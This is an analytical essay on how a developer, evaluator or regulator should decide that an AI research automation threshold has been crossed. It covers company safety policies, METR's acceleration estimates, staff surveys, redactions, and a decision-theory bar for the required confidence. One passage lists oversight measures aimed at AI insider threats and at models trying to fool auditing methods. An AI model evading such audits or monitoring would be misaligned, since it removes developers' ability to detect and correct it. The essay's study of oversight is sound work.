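# Standards of proof and default presumptions for declaring that an AI research automation threshold has been crossed

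## The threshold, the declaration and the two ways of getting it wrong

An AI research automation threshold is a set level of AI capability, or of AI-driven speed-up in research. A company or government chooses the level in advance, and stated duties begin when it is reached. The research here is the work of making better AI systems: proposing changes to a model or its training, writing the code, running experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. AI systems already do a good part of this. If they did nearly all of it, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Some companies pursue it openly. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

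AI companies set these thresholds because they worry about how fast risks could develop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that faster AI research could by itself make every other danger from AI, including biological weapons, develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) raises a similar concern that new risks could emerge faster than the company's present oversight can identify them. Twelve AI companies have published policies of this type since a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommends that such policies take an if-then form, in which a matching safeguard must be in place if a measure of risk reaches a set level.

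No instrument can show that the "if" has been met, so someone has to weigh the evidence and declare a crossing. This certifier could be the developer, an outside evaluator or a public body, and at present it is mostly the developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the leadership approves or rejects them. The people who declare the crossing therefore also run the company that has to bear the consequences. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must provide a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

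### Replacing researchers and speeding up progress

Thresholds for research automation come in two kinds. A replacement threshold concerns whether a model could take over the jobs of a research staff. A speed-up threshold concerns how much AI progress as a whole has accelerated, regardless of who or what is doing the work. A company could cross either one without crossing the other. It might double its pace while people still make all the important decisions, or it might automate every research job and find that progress is still limited by the supply of computer chips.

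Anthropic has one threshold of each kind, and meeting either is enough. The replacement clause of version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, is met when Anthropic's models can fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A model that could do all of their work at ten times the price would not meet it, nor would one that could replace every engineer but none of the scientists.

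The speed-up clause requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which aggregate AI capabilities improve. The word "expect" allows a forecast in place of a measurement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives a practical reason for allowing this, which is that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind the models being measured is already over. Anthropic relied on a forecast when it declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

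The doubling is measured against the higher of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three model generations under that condition. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and in a way that makes even greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues.

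The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without those tools. Anthropic would still not count this as a crossing, because the overall pace has not risen and there may be no reason to expect it to. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it concedes has been hard to define in a workable way.

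The wording also mixes degrees of certainty. Anthropic introduces the speed-up clause by referring to reasons that "likely" relate to automation, but its detailed definition requires only a "plausible" link. If "likely" means better than even odds and "plausible" means well short of that, the same data could meet one standard and fail the other. Anthropic gives no level of confidence for the doubling itself.

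### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The result is a 9-fold "effective scale-up", as if the developer had used 9 times the computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that has doubled its rate of progress would achieve roughly an 81-fold scale-up in one year.

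The natural mistake is to expect 18. Progress of this sort compounds, so the rate has to be compared on a logarithmic scale. If *g* is the current yearly scale-up and *g*₀ the baseline, then

acceleration factor = log *g* / log *g*₀

where the acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to the research. An 81-fold year gives log 81 / log 9 = 2. An 18-fold year gives about 1.3, well below the threshold.

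The same example helps explain why doubling progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI tools double every researcher's productivity and, generously, that this doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. If computing power still grows 3-fold, the total is 27-fold, an acceleration factor of 1.5. Reaching 81-fold with the same growth in computing power would require algorithms to improve 27-fold in the year, three times their normal pace. The gap is probably wider in practice, because doubling research effort may not double the results. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers could take to mean doubled productivity, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in an April update. A survey in which engineers report getting twice as much done is therefore not enough to show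 that the company has crossed its threshold.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. This is close to the productivity measure that Anthropic disclaims. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, and a model can reach it by meeting either of two indicators. What OpenAI calls the leading indicator is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a full generation's improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

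OpenAI's speed-up criterion for its Critical level is an acceleration factor of about 5, while Anthropic's is 2. OpenAI also requires that the model cause the improvement, while Anthropic requires only a plausible link, and OpenAI's lagging indicator has no counterpart to Anthropic's "expect". Anthropic could therefore easily cross its threshold on facts that would leave OpenAI far short of its own.

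These OpenAI levels date from April 2025 and may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the framework to classify models in September.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates replacing researchers from speeding up research. One level covers AI that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The other covers AI whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

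### What a declaration sets in motion

How much a wrong declaration costs depends on what the declaration triggers, and here the companies differ a good deal.

When a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI must meet a set standard of security controls. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls fit for that level. On paper, this is the heaviest consequence in either policy, but development can resume once those measures are specified. OpenAI first applied the Critical label to a model in *Path to Astra*, in the cybersecurity category, and paired the label with stronger safeguards for the model's release.

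Constantin reported that, before that decision, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), put its largest training run on hold and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing bill. A company that takes steps like these because of a mistaken declaration loses time and money that it cannot get back.

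Anthropic's duties used to be stricter. In the first version of its policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has kept its own plans apart from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its own plans at the research automation threshold are these:

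- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development activity and uses AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, both human and AI;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave, including attempts to fool its own auditing methods;
- in-house testing of its safeguards that finds more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do collectively;
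- published risk reports on all of this, which at least one disinterested outside expert reviews.

Anthropic had started or finished some of this before the declaration. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the in-house testing goal as complete in October. Declaring a crossing adds little burden for those items.

The declaration can, however, make outside review compulsory. Anthropic must complete a full external review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research automation threshold. Reviewers then see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The speed-up clause is about a trend, so a company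 could declare the threshold met because of models it has yet to build. The drafting leaves it unclear whether any existing model would then become "highly capable".

Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on the same label. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed. The delay lasts until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such arguments, it must match their protections or delay until it can. Neither commitment applies in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards. Both also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, which it admits will often be too little.

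A declaration can also have legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. They also found that most companies hedge their most significant commitments, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". This wording would make a violation hard to establish.

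Companies can also hold back when no threshold requires it. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) considers this offer hopelessly small. Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to go further and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A certifier would still have to determine when a developer had reached a legal limit.

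### The two errors and the language of proof

A certifier can declare a crossing that has not happened (a false positive) or fail to declare one that has (a false negative). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised the possibility of a false negative in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, months before the company declared it.

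A false negative leaves a developer running fast-improving systems without the logging, security or outside scrutiny it had judged necessary. The harm from a false positive depends on which duties are attached to the threshold. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause but a very weak one against keeping better logs.

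The evidence is rarely conclusive, so a certifier needs rules for deciding under doubt, and the law has well-developed terms for them. The standard of proof is how confident the certifier must be before making the declaration. In most US civil lawsuits, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The burden of proof covers two duties that people often confuse. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince, and whoever bears it loses if the question remains unresolved. The two can fall on different parties. For example, a developer might have to hand over its internal data, while a regulator has to use that data to convince a panel that the threshold has been crossed.

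A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once someone proves a different one, unless the affected party proves otherwise. Many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead. The family has to prove only the absence, and anyone who says the person is alive has to prove it.

Ruling out a crossing means showing, to a stated confidence, that it has not happened. This is a much stronger claim than having no proof that it has. The claim becomes harder to support when the available tests are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer measure further gains. Precautionary treatment means applying the duties of a crossed threshold without declaring that anyone has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model had not crossed an earlier threshold but acknowledged that confidently ruling out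 a crossing was getting harder, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

Any rule for declaring a crossing has to specify four things: what must be proved, who must prove it, how sure they must be, and what is assumed until then. Anthropic has put most of its drafting effort into the first, which it revised in both April and July 2026. Under the current policy, the company gathers and judges the evidence, and outsiders comment afterwards. The policy sets no overall figure or legal-style standard for how sure the company must be. Its phrase "if we determine" implies that the threshold counts as not met until Anthropic determines that it has been. The company's 2024 policy set the opposite default by requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, so an open question counted against the developer.

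## What the available evidence can and cannot establish

A certifier has to rely on indirect evidence, because no company will dismiss its research staff to test whether a model could replace them, and the pace of AI progress has no agreed unit of measurement. This evidence includes tests of what models can do, the opinions of people who use them, trends in benchmark scores, and arguments about what caused those trends. The errors in most of this evidence are at least partly predictable.

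### Ruling in and ruling out

A rule-in test is at least as hard as the threshold itself, so any model that passes has crossed it. If a model designed and trained a better successor with no human help and at normal cost, nobody could reasonably deny that it can replace researchers. Such tests are expensive, and a company that waits for a pass will usually declare the crossing late.

A rule-out test is easy enough that every model that has crossed the threshold would pass it, so a model that fails has not crossed. A pass is inconclusive, because the model may still be far below the threshold. A failure is weaker evidence if the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts, since someone else might get better results from the same model.

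A proxy is an easier test that stands in for the threshold. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used two proxies to assess whether the model could automate research in any field that might lead to catastrophe. It used AI research as an early proxy for all those fields, and the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher as a proxy for AI research. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not do the junior job could not do the senior ones, and that a model that could not automate AI research presumably could not automate weapons research either.

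In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR thought the link between fields was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence on which fields show early signs of automation first.

METR's other, more damaging objection was that research progress could speed up massively even if no model could do a researcher's whole job. AI systems might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people keep choosing the direction. A proxy can rule out a danger only if the danger cannot arise without the proxy also being met. Even a well-run test of whether models can replace researchers therefore cannot rule out a speed-up, since the speed-up could happen without replacement.

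A proxy also needs a safety margin between the test and the threshold, large enough to cover measurement errors and any progress models make before the next test. Anthropic included a small margin when it asked staff what Opus 4.6 could do within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

Once models start passing an easy proxy test, it can no longer rule out that they have crossed the threshold. Evaluators then need a harder test, which sits closer to the threshold and leaves less margin. By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

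### Longer tasks and wider intervals

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, its estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time human experts need to complete it, which testers record for a large set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

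The 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the width to a nearly saturated set of tasks. Few of the tasks are very long, and the times humans need for the long ones are more often guessed than measured.

METR had already tried to fix this in January by enlarging the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, and within weeks the ratio was back up to about 5.5 for Opus 4.6.

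Given numbers like these, a company may need a very large safety margin. Suppose it wanted to rule out a horizon of 100 hours (an invented limit) until its next test in four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original trend, so the company would allow a factor of 2 for growth. It would allow another factor of 5.5 for measurement error, which is the upper bound of Opus 4.6's interval (66 hours) divided by its central estimate (12 hours). Multiplying the two gives a margin of 11, so the company could clear only a model with an estimated horizon below about nine hours. It could not clear Opus 4.6, even though that model's central estimate is only about an eighth of the limit.

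*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks far longer than the original ones, and some open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

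Failures like these are good evidence that models cannot fully replace researchers, since some researchers design evaluations as part of their jobs. They are weak evidence about whether models speed up research, because people can supply the judgement while models do the rest. Training has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Tests are also easiest to write in those fields, so a certifier who relies on such tests will probably overrate models as researchers. Saturation has the opposite effect, because a test cannot show further improvement once models score near the maximum.

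### Sixteen employees and one question

In a survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people initially chose a different one. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

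One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It dropped the point from an updated version, expecting Anthropic to correct the report. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

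The answer options were a larger problem than the error in the count. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have ticked the same box as fifteen who each thought it was 1 percent, so even unanimous answers would not show which of these was the average estimate. METR objected that the answers were consistent with any probability from 0 to 50 percent, while Anthropic was using them to support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

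Several features of the survey also favoured a low answer. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that their responses would help rule in or rule out ASL-4, a higher safety level in its policy. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it did not correct anyone who had erred in the other direction. METR considered the wording and the follow-ups minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

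METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with the tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how newer trials became unreliable because developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most, a trial will understate the speed-up.

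METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Months of public use can confirm a decision only after the company has released the model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough evidence on the speed-up clause is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

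Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for models it had not released. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the date each model became available to most employees is among the most useful facts in the assessment. A model can speed up research inside a company while the public still knows only its predecessor.

METR's access was limited in that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions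 could affect its future access to companies.

The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Models saturate different benchmarks at different times, so a composite can track progress for longer than any single test. METR compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025. The later slope was about 1.9 times the earlier one (interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

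Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out the uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its assumption about that distribution, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

An estimate can move that far because an index of ability has no natural unit. A higher score means a better model, but whether ten points near the top of the scale equal ten near the bottom depends on how hard one assumes the top questions to be. Stretching the top of the scale turns a steady climb into an acceleration. Epoch AI had to make a similar choice in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, where it looked for an acceleration in several measures, including METR's time horizons. It used the logarithm of the horizons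 because steady doubling is a straight line on that scale and an ever steeper curve on the raw one.

METR's estimate also depends on the choice of developers, and fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

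METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought it likely that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. That range is rightly wider than the statistical interval because it also has to allow for doubts about the scale and the comparison period. The newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a one-off jump. However, Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

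Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR had recommended that Anthropic report algorithmic efficiency over time as an early indicator. By the autumn it had seen estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

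Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

The hidden evidence may not settle the matter either. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. But because of the redactions, an outsider who wanted to prove that the factor was above or below 2 would have little besides the index, while Anthropic has all of the data. A rule that puts the burden of production on the outsider would therefore be very hard to satisfy.

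### Why a 12-fold personal speed-up fits a doubling

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. On average, they estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their own work roughly 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The 12-fold estimate does not prove that the threshold was crossed long ago, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how it could be consistent with only a doubling of progress.

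In Anthropic's example of an 81-fold gain in one year, algorithms had to improve at three times their normal rate because computing power kept growing at its old pace. Cotra estimates the required speed-up at about 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better algorithms come in turn from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

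rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments follows its past trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Ideas also get harder to find as faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping up the new pace then takes more and more labour, while the human workforce grows at about the old rate. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up might be around 10, close to the staff's 12, though it could easily be much higher or lower.

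Cotra uses "10-fold speed-up" to mean that each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and typing in one day. Giving each researcher a team of ten people would achieve less, because ten people do not do ten times as much valuable work as one.

The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because the result depends on how much weight labour gets. We can run the same model backwards from the staff's figure, using Anthropic's example of equal growth in computing and algorithms and ignoring that ideas get harder to find. With equal weights, 12 times the labour makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast, which gives an acceleration factor of 2.2. The factor is about 1.9 if labour has a weight of 40 percent and about 2.5 if it has 55 percent. Allowing for harder ideas would lower all three. Since the factor can fall on either side of 2, the staff's figure is compatible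 with a doubling but cannot establish one.

The polls may also overstate the increase in useful work. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding up a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI's help they tested far more ideas. Those extra experiments are presumably worth less on average than the ones people would have run anyway.

Counting code instead of opinions raises a similar difficulty. Kwa, a METR researcher, has inferred the speed-up from how much code Anthropic's staff produce, using assumptions that others at METR dispute. One reader of the analysis commented that if coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work that AI cannot speed up, then even instant coding would only double the output. A much larger increase in code could mean that AI has sped up the rest of the job too,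 or that much of the new code is waste.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

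METR called its 80 percent figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80 percent is too high. If AI made researchers much faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power used to train a finished model. Tadepalli weights labour at 55 percent and experiment computing at 45 percent, and finds that allowing for growth in experiment computing brings AI's share below half. With those weights, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes about 7 times the labour if experiment computing stays on trend, but only 3 times as much of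 each if they grow together.

This objection may affect the percentage more than whether the threshold was crossed. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth buying, AI was still part of the cause. A share slightly below half could also count as "substantially due" to automation, particularly when the policy requires only a plausible case.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the pseudonymous nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a rival explanation that would weaken the evidence more. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's scores showed a similar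 acceleration in late 2025, but none in 2024. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic's acceleration may be a later effect of the same training method.

If that is right, the doubling does not meet the automation requirement. If Anthropic then sustained the faster pace for three model generations without much help from AI, that pace would also become the policy's new baseline, and the acceleration factor would fall back towards 1. METR weighed competing explanations, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used, so the public cannot tell how well METR addressed this one.

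The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone but does not exclude a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, in which case the lasting speedup would be less than twofold.

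### Two hypotheses and one interval

Suppose the threshold is an acceleration factor of 2. METR's interval for Anthropic's factor runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are compatible both with the claim that Anthropic has reached the threshold and with the claim that it hasn't. At the interval's level of confidence, the whole interval would have to lie above 2 to prove a crossing, or below 2 to rule one out.

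The same data can neither let a regulator prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold nor let Anthropic prove that it has not, so whichever side bears the burden of persuasion loses. This does not settle what should happen when a developer cannot rule out a crossing.

More data would not soon settle whether the factor is above or below 2. If the true factor were 1.9, the margin of error would have to shrink to about a sixth of its present size before the interval excluded 2. Under ordinary sampling, that would require nearly 40 times as much independent data.

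A certifier might instead ask how probable it is that the factor exceeds 2. METR gives no such probability, and the calculation here is only an illustration. Bot Mutiny gives the interval's level as 95 percent. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, a 95 percent interval spans 3.92 standard deviations:

σ = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.16

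With the curve centred on 1.9, the value 2 lies (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.16, or about 0.32 standard deviations, above the centre. The chance of exceeding 2 is about 0.37. A confidence interval describes how a method performs over many uses. Reading it as a probability for this one case assumes the certifier had no strong view beforehand.

The 0.4 is also sensitive to where the curve is centred. METR's interval is not symmetrical around 1.9 even on a logarithmic scale, where its midpoint is about 2.05. Centring the curve there raises the chance to 0.56, which changes the answer under a "more likely than not" standard.

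The baseline matters just as much. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy instead uses the higher of its two baselines without significant help from AI. If METR's period included an unusually slow stretch, the policy's baseline is higher and the factor is smaller. If AI was already helping a good deal in 2025, the policy's baseline may be lower and the factor larger. Modest adjustments in either direction change the result considerably:

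| Assumption | Central factor | Chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate as published | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| Curve centred on the interval's midpoint | 2.05 | 0.56 |
| Policy's baseline 10 percent above METR's | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| Policy's baseline 10 percent below METR's | 2.11 | 0.63 |

All four rows use the index without accounting for the alternative scales that gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, or for the gap between the well-specified tasks the index covers and the "aggregate" capabilities in Anthropic's policy.

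Cotra nevertheless concluded, from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. In its separate review of the August risk report, METR said only that a crossing by mid-July was "plausible". Anthropic's policy sets no level of confidence for the doubling, so this evidence is enough to declare a crossing if the standard is a best estimate of about 2, but not if it is 95 percent confidence.

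## Setting the required confidence from the costs of each error

METR's interval for Anthropic gives a probability of roughly 0.4 that the company has crossed its threshold. Whether that is enough for a declaration depends on what would happen if the certifier is wrong. Similarly, doctors will prescribe a safe antibiotic when they only suspect a serious infection, but they want much better evidence before they operate. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, expresses this reasoning as a formula.

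### A bar built from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that a developer has crossed the threshold, and write C(FP) and C(FN) for the costs of a false positive and a false negative. A certifier that declares a crossing is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so declaring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(FP). A certifier that does not declare is wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × C(FN). Declaring is the cheaper choice when

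*p* × C(FN) > (1 − *p*) × C(FP)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(FP) / [C(FP) + C(FN)]

The required confidence depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false negative costs R times as much as a false positive, *p* must exceed 1/(1 + R). The required confidence is therefore 50 percent when R = 1, 10 percent when R = 9, and 90 percent when R = 1/9, where a false positive is nine times as costly as a false negative.

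The formula can also be solved for the break-even ratio, which is (1 − *p*)/*p*. For *p* = 0.4, this is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A certifier who thinks that missing a crossing is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore declare at 0.4, even though the threshold has probably not been crossed.

Modest changes to the baseline moved the probability for Anthropic between 0.18 and 0.63, so the break-even ratio ranged from about 4.6 down to 0.6. Someone who sets R at 5 would declare the threshold crossed in all of these cases, while someone who sets it at 0.5 would do so in none. The statistical disputes over the baseline therefore affect the decision only for people whose R falls within the break-even range.

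C(FN) is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that the threshold's duties would have prevented, which may be a small part of the harm that fast AI progress could do. In its November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On that view, missing a crossing in July would have been an error but not a disaster. C(FP) likewise covers only the duties that a mistaken declaration adds to what the developer was already doing.

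### Kaplan's jurors and the legal standards

The formula comes from John Kaplan, a law professor who asked in 1968 when a jury should convict. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his article state the rule as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility (the badness, on any scale of values) of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the disutility of convicting an innocent one. Dg/Di is the same ratio as R. *The Uncertainty of Proof*, a 1976 law review article, derives the rule as above, by comparing the expected disutility of each verdict.

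Read this way, each legal standard implies a view about which mistake is worse. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) collects the usual justifications. Justice John Harlan of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1970 that in an ordinary lawsuit over money, a wrong verdict for the defendant is no more serious than a wrong verdict for the plaintiff. That makes R equal to 1 and gives the "more likely than not" standard, which lawyers call preponderance of the evidence. Harlan thought that convicting an innocent person was worse than acquitting a guilty one, so criminal cases need a higher bar. If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal, the bar is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

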